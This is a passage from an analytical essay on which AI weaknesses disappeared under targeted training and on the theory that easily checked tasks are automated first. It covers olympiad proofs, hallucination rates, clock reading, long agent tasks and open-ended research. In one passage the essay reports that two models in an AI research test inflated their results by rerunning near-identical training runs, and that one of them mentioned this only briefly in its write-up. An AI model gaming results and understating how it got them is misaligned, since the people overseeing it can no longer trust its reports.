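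The change meets the definition of a collapse, at least for the leading models. In spring 2025, every public model scored below 25% on the USAMO. Sixteen months later, Claude Opus 5 received full marks from human experts on new IMO problems. The two contests differ and six problems are a small sample, but the results for dots-note-3.0 and Claude Fable 5 also suggest a collapse. Google, DeepSeek and NVIDIA all documented training aimed at proofs. Writing these proofs no longer requires a huge search. NVIDIA's system generated about 707 million tokens to produce its six proofs, while Claude Opus 5 had a limit of 256,000 tokens per attempt.

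### The forecasts of IMO gold

In November 2021 two AI researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, looked for a concrete question on which their views of AI progress differed. They settled on whether an AI system could win gold at any IMO from 2022 to 2025 under the contest's time limits. Christiano put the probability at less than 8% and Yudkowsky at no less than 16%.

The outcome favours Yudkowsky, but only modestly. Taking the forecasts as 8% and 16%, a gold-level result was twice as likely on his view, which counts as one bit of evidence:

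log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1

If no system had reached gold, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about 0.13 bits. Someone who had trusted the two men equally would now have reason to trust Yudkowsky twice as much on questions of this kind. But Yudkowsky also thought gold by 2025 was unlikely, and one event isn't enough to show that 16% was a good estimate or to settle their wider disagreement about how AI will develop.

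Christiano had also pointed out that at least one contest in four years was likely to be unusually easy, and that this accounted for most of his probability of gold. He put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem under the same conditions below 4%, and said in advance that he would revise his views less if an AI won gold without solving it. This happened in 2025, when AI solved five easy-to-medium problems but not the sixth. The full marks in 2026 came a year after the forecast's deadline.

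In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro solved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls these problems low-hanging fruit. One turned out to be a question from China's 2012 olympiad selection test. Others had still been open, but they were minor and could be solved with known methods.

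## Weaknesses that were targeted and did not collapse

The failures described so far all shrank a great deal, at least under some conditions. To explain why, we need to compare them with weaknesses that developers also targeted but that remained. This comparison includes weaknesses that were measured in 2026 and for which there is evidence of sustained targeting besides the scores themselves. Four common candidates are false statements of fact, misreading clocks and miscounting objects in images, unreliability over long computer tasks, and difficulty with open-ended research. They meet these conditions to very different degrees, and recent results suggest that false statements may no longer belong on the list.

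### False statements of fact

Language models sometimes produce false statements as fluently as true ones, which is usually called hallucination. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) cites a public tracker that, by June 2026, had listed 1,598 US court cases involving AI-invented citations, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. The increase may reflect more lawyers using chatbots, so it doesn't show whether the models got worse.

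Developers have tried to fix this weakness by having models retrieve documents and answer from them, fine-tuning models on specialist fields, and training them to answer "I don't know" when they are uncertain.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives the best-known account of why hallucination persisted. It argues that pretraining makes some false statements inevitable, because a model can't always distinguish a false statement from a true one. For example, if the training text barely mentions the year a village library opened, the model can learn that the sentence needs a year, but many years will look equally plausible.

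The second part of the argument concerns grading. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and declining earns nothing, so guessing pays even when p is 5%. If a wrong answer cost c points instead, the average score from guessing would be

p − c(1 − p)

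which is positive only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 1 point, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 3 points, only above 75%.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists prominent benchmarks that give no credit for admitting uncertainty, including MATH and SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards. They think adding more hallucination tests would not be enough.

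AA-Omniscience, a test from the company Artificial Analysis, does measure guessing. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers, as opposed to declined ones, among the questions a model fails to answer correctly. Voss mistakenly describes one of these rates as a share of all questions. The June figures below come from the blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026), and the others come from Voss.

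| Reported | Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's 2026 AI Index | Grok 4.2, the best of 25 models | about 22% |
| June 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 86% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 48% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 28% |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 4.2% |

Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 81% lower than Grok 4.2's (1 − 4.2/22), although Artificial Analysis had revised the test by then. A model could score 0% by declining every question, but Gemini 4 Carbon answered at least 45% correctly, so it gave false answers to at most 2.3% of all questions (0.55 × 4.2%). Contamination is an unlikely explanation, since memorised answers would make a model right more often without making it decline the remaining questions. It is harder to rule out that Google trained the model to decline in this particular kind of quiz.

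The result fits OpenAI's argument about incentives. AA-Omniscience is one of nine tests in Artificial Analysis' main ranking, so guessing less can now improve a model's position. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes another Google model's high score partly to fewer hallucinations. But incentives can't be the whole explanation, because in June models competing on the same leaderboards had rates from 28% to 94%. Developers must also have made different choices about how cautious their models should be.

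Guessing on factual questions may therefore be a weakness that collapsed late, though the evidence is one model's result on one test. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), only selected users had access to that model in late October. The word "hallucination" also covers other errors, such as adding false details to a summary. On a summarisation test by the company Vectara, updated in July 2026, GPT-5.4 had a hallucination rate of 7%, compared with 3.3% for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. A model can get much better at declining questions it can't answer without getting better at summaries or knowing more facts.

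### Clocks and objects in images

A model that accepts images usually receives them as small patches, which it processes much like tokens of text. To read a clock, it must find both hands, tell which is which, and convert their angles into a time. At h hours and m minutes, measured clockwise from the top,

hour hand = 30h + m/2 degrees

minute hand = 6m degrees

At 12:20, a clock's hour hand is at 10° and its minute hand is at 120°. A model that confuses the two hands reads the time as about 4:02, when the hands would be within two degrees of those same positions. The angles therefore hardly help to detect the mistake, and the model has to compare the hands' lengths.

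*A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports this error on a hand-drawn clock from a test for cognitive decline. The two hands had similar lengths, and the model read 12:20 as 4:00. On another drawing, with the numbers in unusual places, it read 8:20 as 10:30. The paper presents these as ambiguous cases, so they illustrate how models fail without measuring how often.

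In October 2025, *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* reported that many models tended to answer "10:10" whatever time a clock showed. Qwen2.5-VL-72B did so for 73% of photographs of real clocks, and GPT-5 for more than 20%. Few of the clocks in the test showed 10:10, so nearly all of these answers must have been wrong. Clocks in advertisements usually show that time, which may explain the error.

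Reasoning doesn't necessarily help if the model misreads the image. GPT-5 reasoned about a picture of an ammeter, which measures electric current, and answered 26 amperes when the needle was at 20. GPT-5-Mini expressed uncertainty and correctly guessed 20.

In Stanford's 2026 index, the best model scored 50.1% on ClockBench, misreading about half of the clocks. The "10:10" figures come from a test with different clocks, so they can't be compared with this score to calculate a reduction in errors.

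Newer models may be considerably better at reading clocks. In November 2026, *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* used GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and a specialised clock reader to read clocks that an image generator had drawn. Researchers probably wouldn't choose these models as judges if they expected them to misread half of the pictures. But the pictures showed fairly ordinary clocks, such as "a minimalist white clock", and using a model as a judge does not measure its accuracy.

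The evidence that developers targeted clock reading is also weaker than the evidence that they targeted false statements. OpenAI gave o3 the ability to zoom in on parts of an image, which should help with small details, but this was a general improvement. *State Beyond Appearance* (2026) specifically aims to improve dial reading and cites earlier work on training gauge readers with artificial images. Such research shows that people were working on the problem, but not that the developers of the leading models prioritized it. Clock reading is therefore an example of a weakness that lasted into 2026, but only a tentative example of one that resisted targeting.

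Object counting in images needs separate evidence from clock reading, because a model could be able to do one and not the other. Classifying object counting as a collapse or a case of resistance requires an early score and a 2026 score on comparable pictures.

### Whole jobs at a computer

Developers have worked hard on agents, models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor. They have largely succeeded on short, well-defined programming tasks. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench, which leaves little room for improvement given that some of the questions are faulty.

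Longer tasks are harder because the agent has more chances to make a mistake it can't recover from. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs for it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that this horizon rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

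Half the time isn't good enough for most jobs. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every hour of work, its chance of completing a task of t hours is

P(success) = 2^(−t/H)

where H is its 50% time horizon. With a horizon of 12 hours, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 3.9 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 10 minutes. Real failures are not spread so evenly, but the calculation shows how an impressive horizon can coexist with poor reliability.

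Ordinary work also differs from benchmark tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths estimated from METR's work with those observed inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times the lengths OpenAI observed and 41 times those Google observed. Naam extrapolated the estimates from models' scores on a general capability index, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a gap this large suggests that messy work inside a company is much harder than METR's tasks.

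The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Import AI (2026), the success rate was 2.5% when the test came out in October 2025. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1%. The best result had risen more than sixfold, but the failure rate had fallen by only 14%, from 97.5% to 83.9%.

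These figures are from July, and stronger models have come out since. More recently, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two models in the title, which led its overall capability ranking. This was a single workplace with high standards, and a model that falls short of them can still be very useful. But together with the freelance projects, it shows that models were still unreliable on whole jobs in late 2026, even though they were improving quickly.

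### Open-ended research

Leading AI companies say openly that they want to automate AI research, which is good evidence that they are targeting this skill. In two tests from 2026, agents could do much of the technical work but failed at the research as a whole.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models had to invent a better way to train a language model. Researchers had recently developed one, called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, which the models had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol's method appeared to achieve 35% of the human method's improvement, but it slowed training. Adjusting for the slowdown reduced the figure to 15%, and that gain apparently came from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

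Both models also made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from random variation. Claude Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only briefly in its final write-up. Such results take a lot of work to use because a person has to check all of them.

Two newer models had probably seen the human method during training but still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest with a partial version, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments. Models therefore had difficulty implementing the method as well as coming up with it.

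In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and more money for experiments. The researchers who had written the two papers then graded the results as if they were conference submissions. One scored 2 out of 6 overall and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

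The agents completed all the engineering without help. They also proposed directions similar to the human researchers', but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the design. They used less than half of their model budget. Two papers are a small sample, and the original authors knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. However, a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced nearly all the same failures.

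These results seem to conflict with Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, who found that Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts. Their test has eight AI research tasks. The model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The main measure is

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs / computing time the model needs

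for reaching the same score. If an expert needs 40 hours on a graphics processor and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. The expert benchmark for each task was the best attempt by at least two people, from a total of 24.

GPT-4 had a multiplier of 0.03, and Claude Opus 5.5 had 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. As models got much faster at reaching a good result, the multiplier among leading models doubled about every three months after December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of the models' final results, regardless of computing time, doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration.

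The design of the tasks explains much of the remaining disagreement. In *TasteVal*, the problem is already chosen, and a quick, reliable score shows whether an experiment helped. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. A drop is what one would expect if models depend on a clear score, but this one was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts had not faced the harder version.

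Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions. They found many adjustments and combinations of known methods, but no major component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions had none either, which weakens this as evidence against the models. Forty hours of computing may be too little to invent one.

Other tests suggest that choosing a worthwhile question is still difficult for models. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions. METR asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *IdeaTaste* (2026)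 compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with the papers that human researchers went on to write, and found that models matched the researchers' general directions more closely than their concrete approaches. That comparison measures agreement with human researchers, however, and an unusual proposal could still be good.

"AI can't do research" was too broad a description of the weakness even in 2025, because the weakness had collapsed in some parts of research. CORE-Bench asks models to reproduce the results of published studies from their code and data. According to *AI R&D Automation*, the best score rose from 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025, a 94% reduction in errors in 15 months.

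### Dates, labels and chosen cases

Any claim that a weakness has resisted is true only up to a certain date. In June 2026, guessing on factual questions was a reasonable example, since GPT-5.5's rate was 86%. Five months later, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 4.2% made that example doubtful. Experts can also misjudge the pace of progress. In January 2026 Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative.

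Whether a weakness counts as collapsed also depends on how broadly one defines it. Epoch AI divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current systems automate each one. Research as a whole has not collapsed as a weakness, but some of its tasks, such as reproducing published results, would count as collapses if classified separately, while models still do others badly. A fair comparison should use categories of similar breadth, and "counting letters in a word" is far narrower than "doing research".

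A more serious problem is that choosing cases after their outcomes are known can produce a pattern that doesn't exist in the full set. In an invented example, developers targeted 40 weaknesses, of which 20 had answers that were easy to check and 20 did not, and half of each group collapsed. Ease of checking made no difference. But a writer could pick four collapses from the first group and four survivors from the second, and those eight cases would show a perfect relationship between easy checking and collapse.

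Cases can be selected in this way without anyone intending it. The strawberry question became famous partly because anyone could see that the answer was wrong, and the same simplicity made it easy to test later. Long-lasting failures attract attention because they have lasted. The four cases here also came from a search for weaknesses that had persisted, so they can't show what proportion of targeted weaknesses persist. They are more useful for finding exceptions to a proposed explanation, since one well-documented exception disproves a universal rule.

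A better test would fix the list of weaknesses in advance. Researchers could take every weakness in surveys published by the end of 2023, record what developers did about each one, and measure them all again, including those nobody talks about any more, on new test items. They would also have to decide beforehand how to divide broad weaknesses into parts and how to judge whether an answer is easy to check. Steinhardt's forecasting contest on MATH did something similar for a single benchmark, setting the test and the dates before anyone knew the scores.

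## The argument that checkable tasks fall first

The best-known explanation of why some weaknesses collapsed and others lasted is that AI improves fastest at tasks whose answers are easy to check. Jason Wei stated it most boldly in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). His "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify".

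Nobody has a unit for ease of training or for verifiability, so "proportional" can only mean that one tends to rise with the other. Jason Wei does list five properties that make a task verifiable:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scale: a developer can check many solutions at the same time.
- Low noise: the result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
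- Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions as better or worse, instead of only passing or failing them.

One of his examples, finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons with sides of length 1, has all five. A program can check that the eleven fit without overlapping and then measure the outer one, and a smaller outer hexagon is always better. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best, works on problems of this kind.

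His explanation is that a quick and accurate check lets a developer adjust a network many times, with a lot of information in each adjustment. To get from there to the claim that checkable weaknesses collapse first, the argument needs three premises:

1. Training improves a model at whatever a developer can score at scale.
2. A developer can score a task at scale if it has the five properties.
3. Developers train their models on what they can score.

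Jason Wei's evidence is mostly historical. He points out that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that models have solved most of them so far. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so there are almost no hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison. Suppose that 95 of 100 benchmarks are easy to check and models have solved 76 of them, or 80%. If models have solved four of the other five, also 80%, checkability made no difference. *Benchmarking Real Work* similarly argues that tests of software agents include too few tasks that are hard to evaluate.

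### Easier than solving, or simply cheap

"Easy to check" can mean that checking takes less work than solving, as with a Sudoku. Jason Wei calls this relative ease "asymmetry of verification". The phrase can also mean that checking takes little time or money, however hard the solving is. Two of Wei's five properties, speed and scale, describe this absolute ease.

A task that is easy to check is often easier to check than to solve, but not always. Jason Wei lists adding two 900-digit numbers as an exception to this asymmetry, because a person who checks the sum has to do the addition again. A computer can redo it in far less than a second, so the check is still quick. The same is true of counting letters, where the line of Python that checks the answer also produces it.

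| | Cheap to check | Costly to check |
|---|---|---|
| Checking takes much less work than solving | A Sudoku; a contest problem with an answer key | An olympiad proof that people have to mark |
| Checking takes as much work as solving, or more | Adding two 900-digit numbers; counting letters | Whether a new diet improves health |

*LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) defines a cheap check as one that costs less than solving the task, so it treats "cheap" and "cheaper than solving" as the same thing. But one of its examples is checking a calculation with a calculator, which repeats the calculation. Greenblatt (2026), in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, uses the clumsier but safer phrase "easy-and-cheap-to-verify" for the software tasks at which AI has improved most.

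Reinforcement learning depends on answers being easy to check in absolute terms, not just easier to check than to find. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts at its training problems. If those had been proofs, and a mathematician had needed 15 minutes to mark each one, the marking would have taken about 660 working years, even though reading a proof is much easier than finding one.

A developer can often make checking cheap by paying for it in advance. If preparing an answer key costs K, the model makes n attempts at the problem, and comparing one attempt with the key costs v, then

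cost per check = K/n + v

If an expert spends an hour on the answer to a problem and the model attempts that problem 200 times, the expert has spent 18 seconds per attempt, and comparing each attempt with the answer takes almost no effort. Test cases for a program work the same way.

*Rethinking Verifiability* points out that without the answer key, checking a contest answer is almost as much work as solving the problem, since a bare number reveals little about how the model reached it. The key is available in training, but not to a user who asks the trained model a new question. Easy checking in training can therefore make a model very good at AIME problems, while its users have no easy way to catch the few answers that are still wrong.

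How much easier a task is to check than to solve matters most when nobody knows the answer yet. An unsolved packing problem has no answer key, so AlphaEvolve depends on being able to test a proposed arrangement without knowing the best one. *Rethinking Verifiability* treats this as separate from training on solved problems, and evidence from one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

### Training improves what the score measures

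Final-answer mathematics supports the first premise well, since rewarding correct answers accounted for most of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024. But the score may measure less than people want from the task. METR's *Research Update* (2025) looked at agents' work on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The agents often wrote code that worked but that the projects could not easily use as it stood, because of problems with test coverage, formatting or general quality. A program that only runs the tests would have passed this code, so the check was, in Jason Wei's terms, fast and scalable but noisy.

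Factual questions have the same problem. They have answer keys, so they are easy to mark, but the usual marking rewarded guessing. Whether a task has low noise depends on the task, the scoring rule and what the developer wants.

### Letters, clocks and the choice of what to train

Counting letters has all five properties, including the last, since a program can measure how far a count is from the right one. It had them long before GPT-4o, which still miscounted letters. Fine-tuning on a few thousand words then removed nearly all of its errors in counting the letter r, so training was as easy as Jason Wei's first claim implies. The third premise failed, probably because no developer had thought the skill worth training. So a task can be checkable for years and remain unsolved until somebody works on it.

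Karpathy's version of the argument leaves more room for this. Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, an essay from November 2025, compares AI with earlier computing. Programmers could automate a job in the 1980s if they could specify its steps, as with typing or bookkeeping. Developers can now automate a job if a model can practise it, which requires three things:

- The model can start a new attempt.
- It can make many attempts.
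- An automatic process can reward each one.

Karpathy's first condition, that a task can be restarted, isn't on Jason Wei's list, and it excludes much work. A program can restart a game of chess, but a company can't rerun a merger negotiation with the same people to see whether a different opening offer would have worked better. Karpathy expects creative and strategic tasks to lag, along with those that combine knowledge of the world, context and common sense. In his view, these tasks have to improve through imitation or through skills that carry over from other training, which he considers much less dependable.

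In a 2026 write-up that MarketNews reprints, Karpathy added a second factor, "training attention". On this view, uneven abilities depend both on whether developers can check a task and on whether they train for it. This explains letter counting much better than checkability alone does. It also makes the theory harder to test, because outsiders have as much difficulty establishing which tasks received training attention as which ones developers targeted.

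Reading clocks raises the same difficulty. A program can draw a million clock faces, each with a known time, and give partial credit based on how many minutes off an answer is. Yet in 2026 even the best model in Stanford's index still misread many clocks. Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* suggests adding pictures to the old format of easily graded questions, because visual and spatial reasoning seems to lag behind reasoning about text. The article admits that this is one observer's impression, but if it is right, difficulty in grading can't explain the lag.

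Models' trouble reading clocks counts against the first premise only if developers trained hard on the task without success. There is little evidence that the makers of the leading models did, so the third premise may again be the one that is wrong. To find out, a developer could train a leading model on drawn clocks until it read new drawings almost perfectly, then test it on photographs of real ones. Success would suggest that developers had neglected the task, while failure would mean that training on artificial examples that are easy to score doesn't always produce the skill people want.

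### Proofs and the meaning of "verifiable"

At the start of 2025, Olympiad proofs in ordinary English lacked at least two of the five properties. Mathematicians mostly agreed on which proofs were valid, but no program could check them, and people were far too slow at it. By July 2026 models were getting full marks for them.

One way to defend the law is to count a model that grades proofs as a verifier, which is reasonable because none of the five properties requires the checker to be an ordinary program. But a model can also grade essays, business plans and poems in seconds. If any model grader counts, nearly every task is fast and scalable to check, and the law depends almost entirely on agreement about what is good and on low noise.

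The noise can be serious, as DeepSeek found with its helpfulness grader. Its proof grader worked better, but only after a lot of further development. Before that, nobody could have predicted the grader's accuracy from the task alone. The law still explains why proofs improved once a good grader existed, but it would have been much less useful for predicting when they would improve.

Alternatively, "verifiable" could describe only tasks that have an exact automatic check. This narrower definition makes the theory clearer but less accurate. Proofs in English lack such a check but fell anyway, so they are a counterexample to the idea that only verifiable tasks fall, although Jason Wei never quite makes that claim.

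*Rethinking Verifiability* speculates that Google DeepMind and OpenAI trained for the 2025 olympiad by comparing their models' proofs with expert proofs, which would serve as a kind of answer key. Neither company has confirmed this. DeepSeek's results show that an answer key isn't necessary, because its grader judged proofs without one.

### Why some tasks are hard to check

A task that is hard to verify now may not stay that way if developers can build a checker for it. "Hard to verify" also covers several unrelated obstacles, only some of which can be overcome with more money or time.

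| Why checking is hard | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Each check is expensive | Whether a new way to train a language model works | Cheaper computing, smaller trial runs |
| The answer comes late | Whether a new diet improves health | Waiting, or practising on old cases |
| People disagree about the goal | Which of two poems is better | Narrowing the goal, asking many readers |
| The check covers part of the goal | Whether a project can use some new code | More tests, human review |
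| One hidden flaw is enough to fail | Whether a program has no security holes | Formal proof, repeated searches |
| All attempts are too poor to rank | Research code by a 2023 model | Partial credit, better models |

*Benchmarking Real Work* separates tasks whose goal is unclear from those whose goal is clear but hard to confirm. The distinction matters for forecasts because more computing power makes an expensive experiment cheaper but doesn't establish which poem is best. Tasks whose only problem is expense should therefore become trainable sooner than tasks with no agreed goal.

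*LLM verification* (2025) instead divides tasks by what the right answer depends on. If it depends on human judgment, as with whether a paragraph is clear, checking is easy because a reader can simply look. If it depends on facts about the world, as with the diet, checking is hard. This conflicts with Jason Wei's first property when readers disagree. Asking a hundred people which poem they prefer is quick, but a developer who trains on the answers will get a model that writes popular poems, which may or may not be good.

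In security, it is easier to check that a vulnerability exists than that a program has none. Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026) notes that a model that thinks it has found a vulnerability can test whether it really works. A successful attack confirms the vulnerability, but an unsuccessful search doesn't establish that the program is safe, because the next search might find something. The law should therefore apply much more readily to finding vulnerabilities than to certifying that there are none.

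Elicit, a company that sells AI research tools, tries to make hard checks easier. Its methods include splitting a question into parts, tracing each claim to its source and checking whether answers are consistent. These may well help with long reports that nobody has time to verify as a whole. But Elicit describes them in an update for its investors, which includes no measurements of how well they work.

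*three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, in the last row of the table, describes a test in which twelve models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, tried to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety. In that experiment, a small network judges which digit a picture shows from only six of its pixels. Two players take turns revealing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The test had 14 requirements for a correct program, and each model got three attempts.

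Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when judged as simply right or wrong, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. GPT-4o still left difficult parts unwritten or got the players' search method wrong. Attempts by GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly right but contained small errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the two opponents cooperate. All three GPT-5.6 attempts largely reproduced the experiment.

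A list like this could make a difference in training. Suppose that three attempts meet 5, 7 and 9 of the 14 requirements. With a pass-or-fail reward, all three score 0 and DeepSeek's algorithm learns nothing from them. If the reward is the number of requirements met, the mean is 7 and the standard deviation about 1.63, so the advantages are

(5 − 7)/1.63 ≈ −1.22, (7 − 7)/1.63 = 0, (9 − 7)/1.63 ≈ +1.22

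and training can favour the best attempt over the worst. The author argues that the task would have looked impossible to check in 2023 only because the attempts were so bad. This is a single task, and nobody trained a model on the list to see whether it worked. But it is a good reason to distrust confident claims that a task can never have a useful score.

### Whether the law could turn out to be wrong

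Jason Wei's second claim covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", so critics can fairly object that no evidence could refute it. If models still misread clocks in 2030, a defender could say that reading clocks isn't possible for them or, because the claim has no deadline, that the solution is still to come. Wei does set a rough deadline in one place, where he expects AI to solve any solvable problem with all five properties "in the next few years", but a defender could still say that any problem left unsolved wasn't solvable.

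The reply is that the law still predicts an order. If two tasks are about equally difficult and developers work on both, the more checkable one should fall first. This prediction could be false, but mathematics gives it some support. Models did well on the AIME, which asks only for final answers, before they did well on olympiad proofs. AIME problems are also easier, however, so this comparison doesn't isolate checkability. AlphaProof, which wrote formal proofs that a program could check, came close to the olympiad gold standard a year before models reached it with proofs in English.

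Models wrote gold-level olympiad proofs before they could read clocks reliably, even though reading a clock is far easier to check and easier for people to do. The prediction that checkable tasks fall first therefore holds only if it is limited to tasks that developers work on equally, because companies competed publicly for olympiad medals but not on reading clocks.

A fair test would pair tasks of similar difficulty and similar targeting, have people rate how checkable each one is, and then wait. If checkability made no difference, the more checkable task would come first in half of the pairs on average. The probability of at least nine successes in ten pairs would be

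(10 + 1)/2¹⁰ ≈ 1.1%

so even ten well-chosen pairs could provide useful evidence. The raters would have to avoid a trap that the 14 requirements reveal. People may call a task uncheckable because current models are bad at it. Their ratings would then partly measure how far models still had to go, and would predict progress even if checking had no effect on it.

### The "growing chasm"

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They discuss forecasts that AI will soon automate AI research and argue that most tests behind these forecasts use tasks on which success is easy to confirm, so rapid progress on them may be weak evidence about research as a whole.

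Their main evidence is the experiment in which expert reviewers rejected both papers by AI agents. It shows a gap at one date, but researchers would need scores for both kinds of task on at least two dates to show that the gap is growing. The closest figures come from CORE-Bench, on which most errors disappeared in 15 months, and the Remote Labor Index, on which the best model still failed at most freelance projects after nine months. By that measure, AI progressed much further on the checkable task. But the success rate on the freelance projects also rose several times over, which is consistent with early progress on a hard test.

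A growing gap would not establish that checkability is the cause, either. Greenblatt has a separate category for software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and also need few new ideas, and Elicit also describes progress as fastest on tasks with both features. The rejected papers had neither feature, since the agents had to come up with a convincing approach and no program could check whether it was convincing.

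Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with newer models. The reviewers also scored each paper, which gives a finer measure than acceptance or rejection. If later papers score higher, models will have improved at open-ended research even if reviewers still reject the papers.

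## Explanations other than verifiability

Letter counting and clock reading show that ease of checking alone doesn't determine which weaknesses disappear. Five other explanations are plausible, and several could be true at once.

### Abilities that only needed drawing out

A model may fail at a task it can already do. GPT-4o sometimes miscounted letters when it answered immediately but almost never when it reasoned first, and Datta and colleagues found correct letter counts inside smaller models that gave wrong answers. Epoch AI makes a similar argument about proofs, that the 2025 olympiad showed better reliability and little new ability. If most weaknesses are like this, developers can remove them quickly because training has little to add.

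The usual test of this idea is pass@k. To estimate the chance of at least one success in k attempts, researchers let a model make n attempts at a problem, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts chosen at random are all wrong. For example, a model that gets 2 of 64 attempts right has a pass@1 of only 3% but a pass@32 of 75%. If training then raises the 2 to 48, pass@1 jumps to 75%, although the model could already reach the answer.

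Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better when given one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that training made good solutions more likely but added no new ones and lost some rare ones. Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's solutions, did add ability.

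Smaller studies point the same way. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 school problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report on practical experience with this kind of training, first-attempt accuracy rose by about two points while the share of problems solved within 64 attempts fell by about three.

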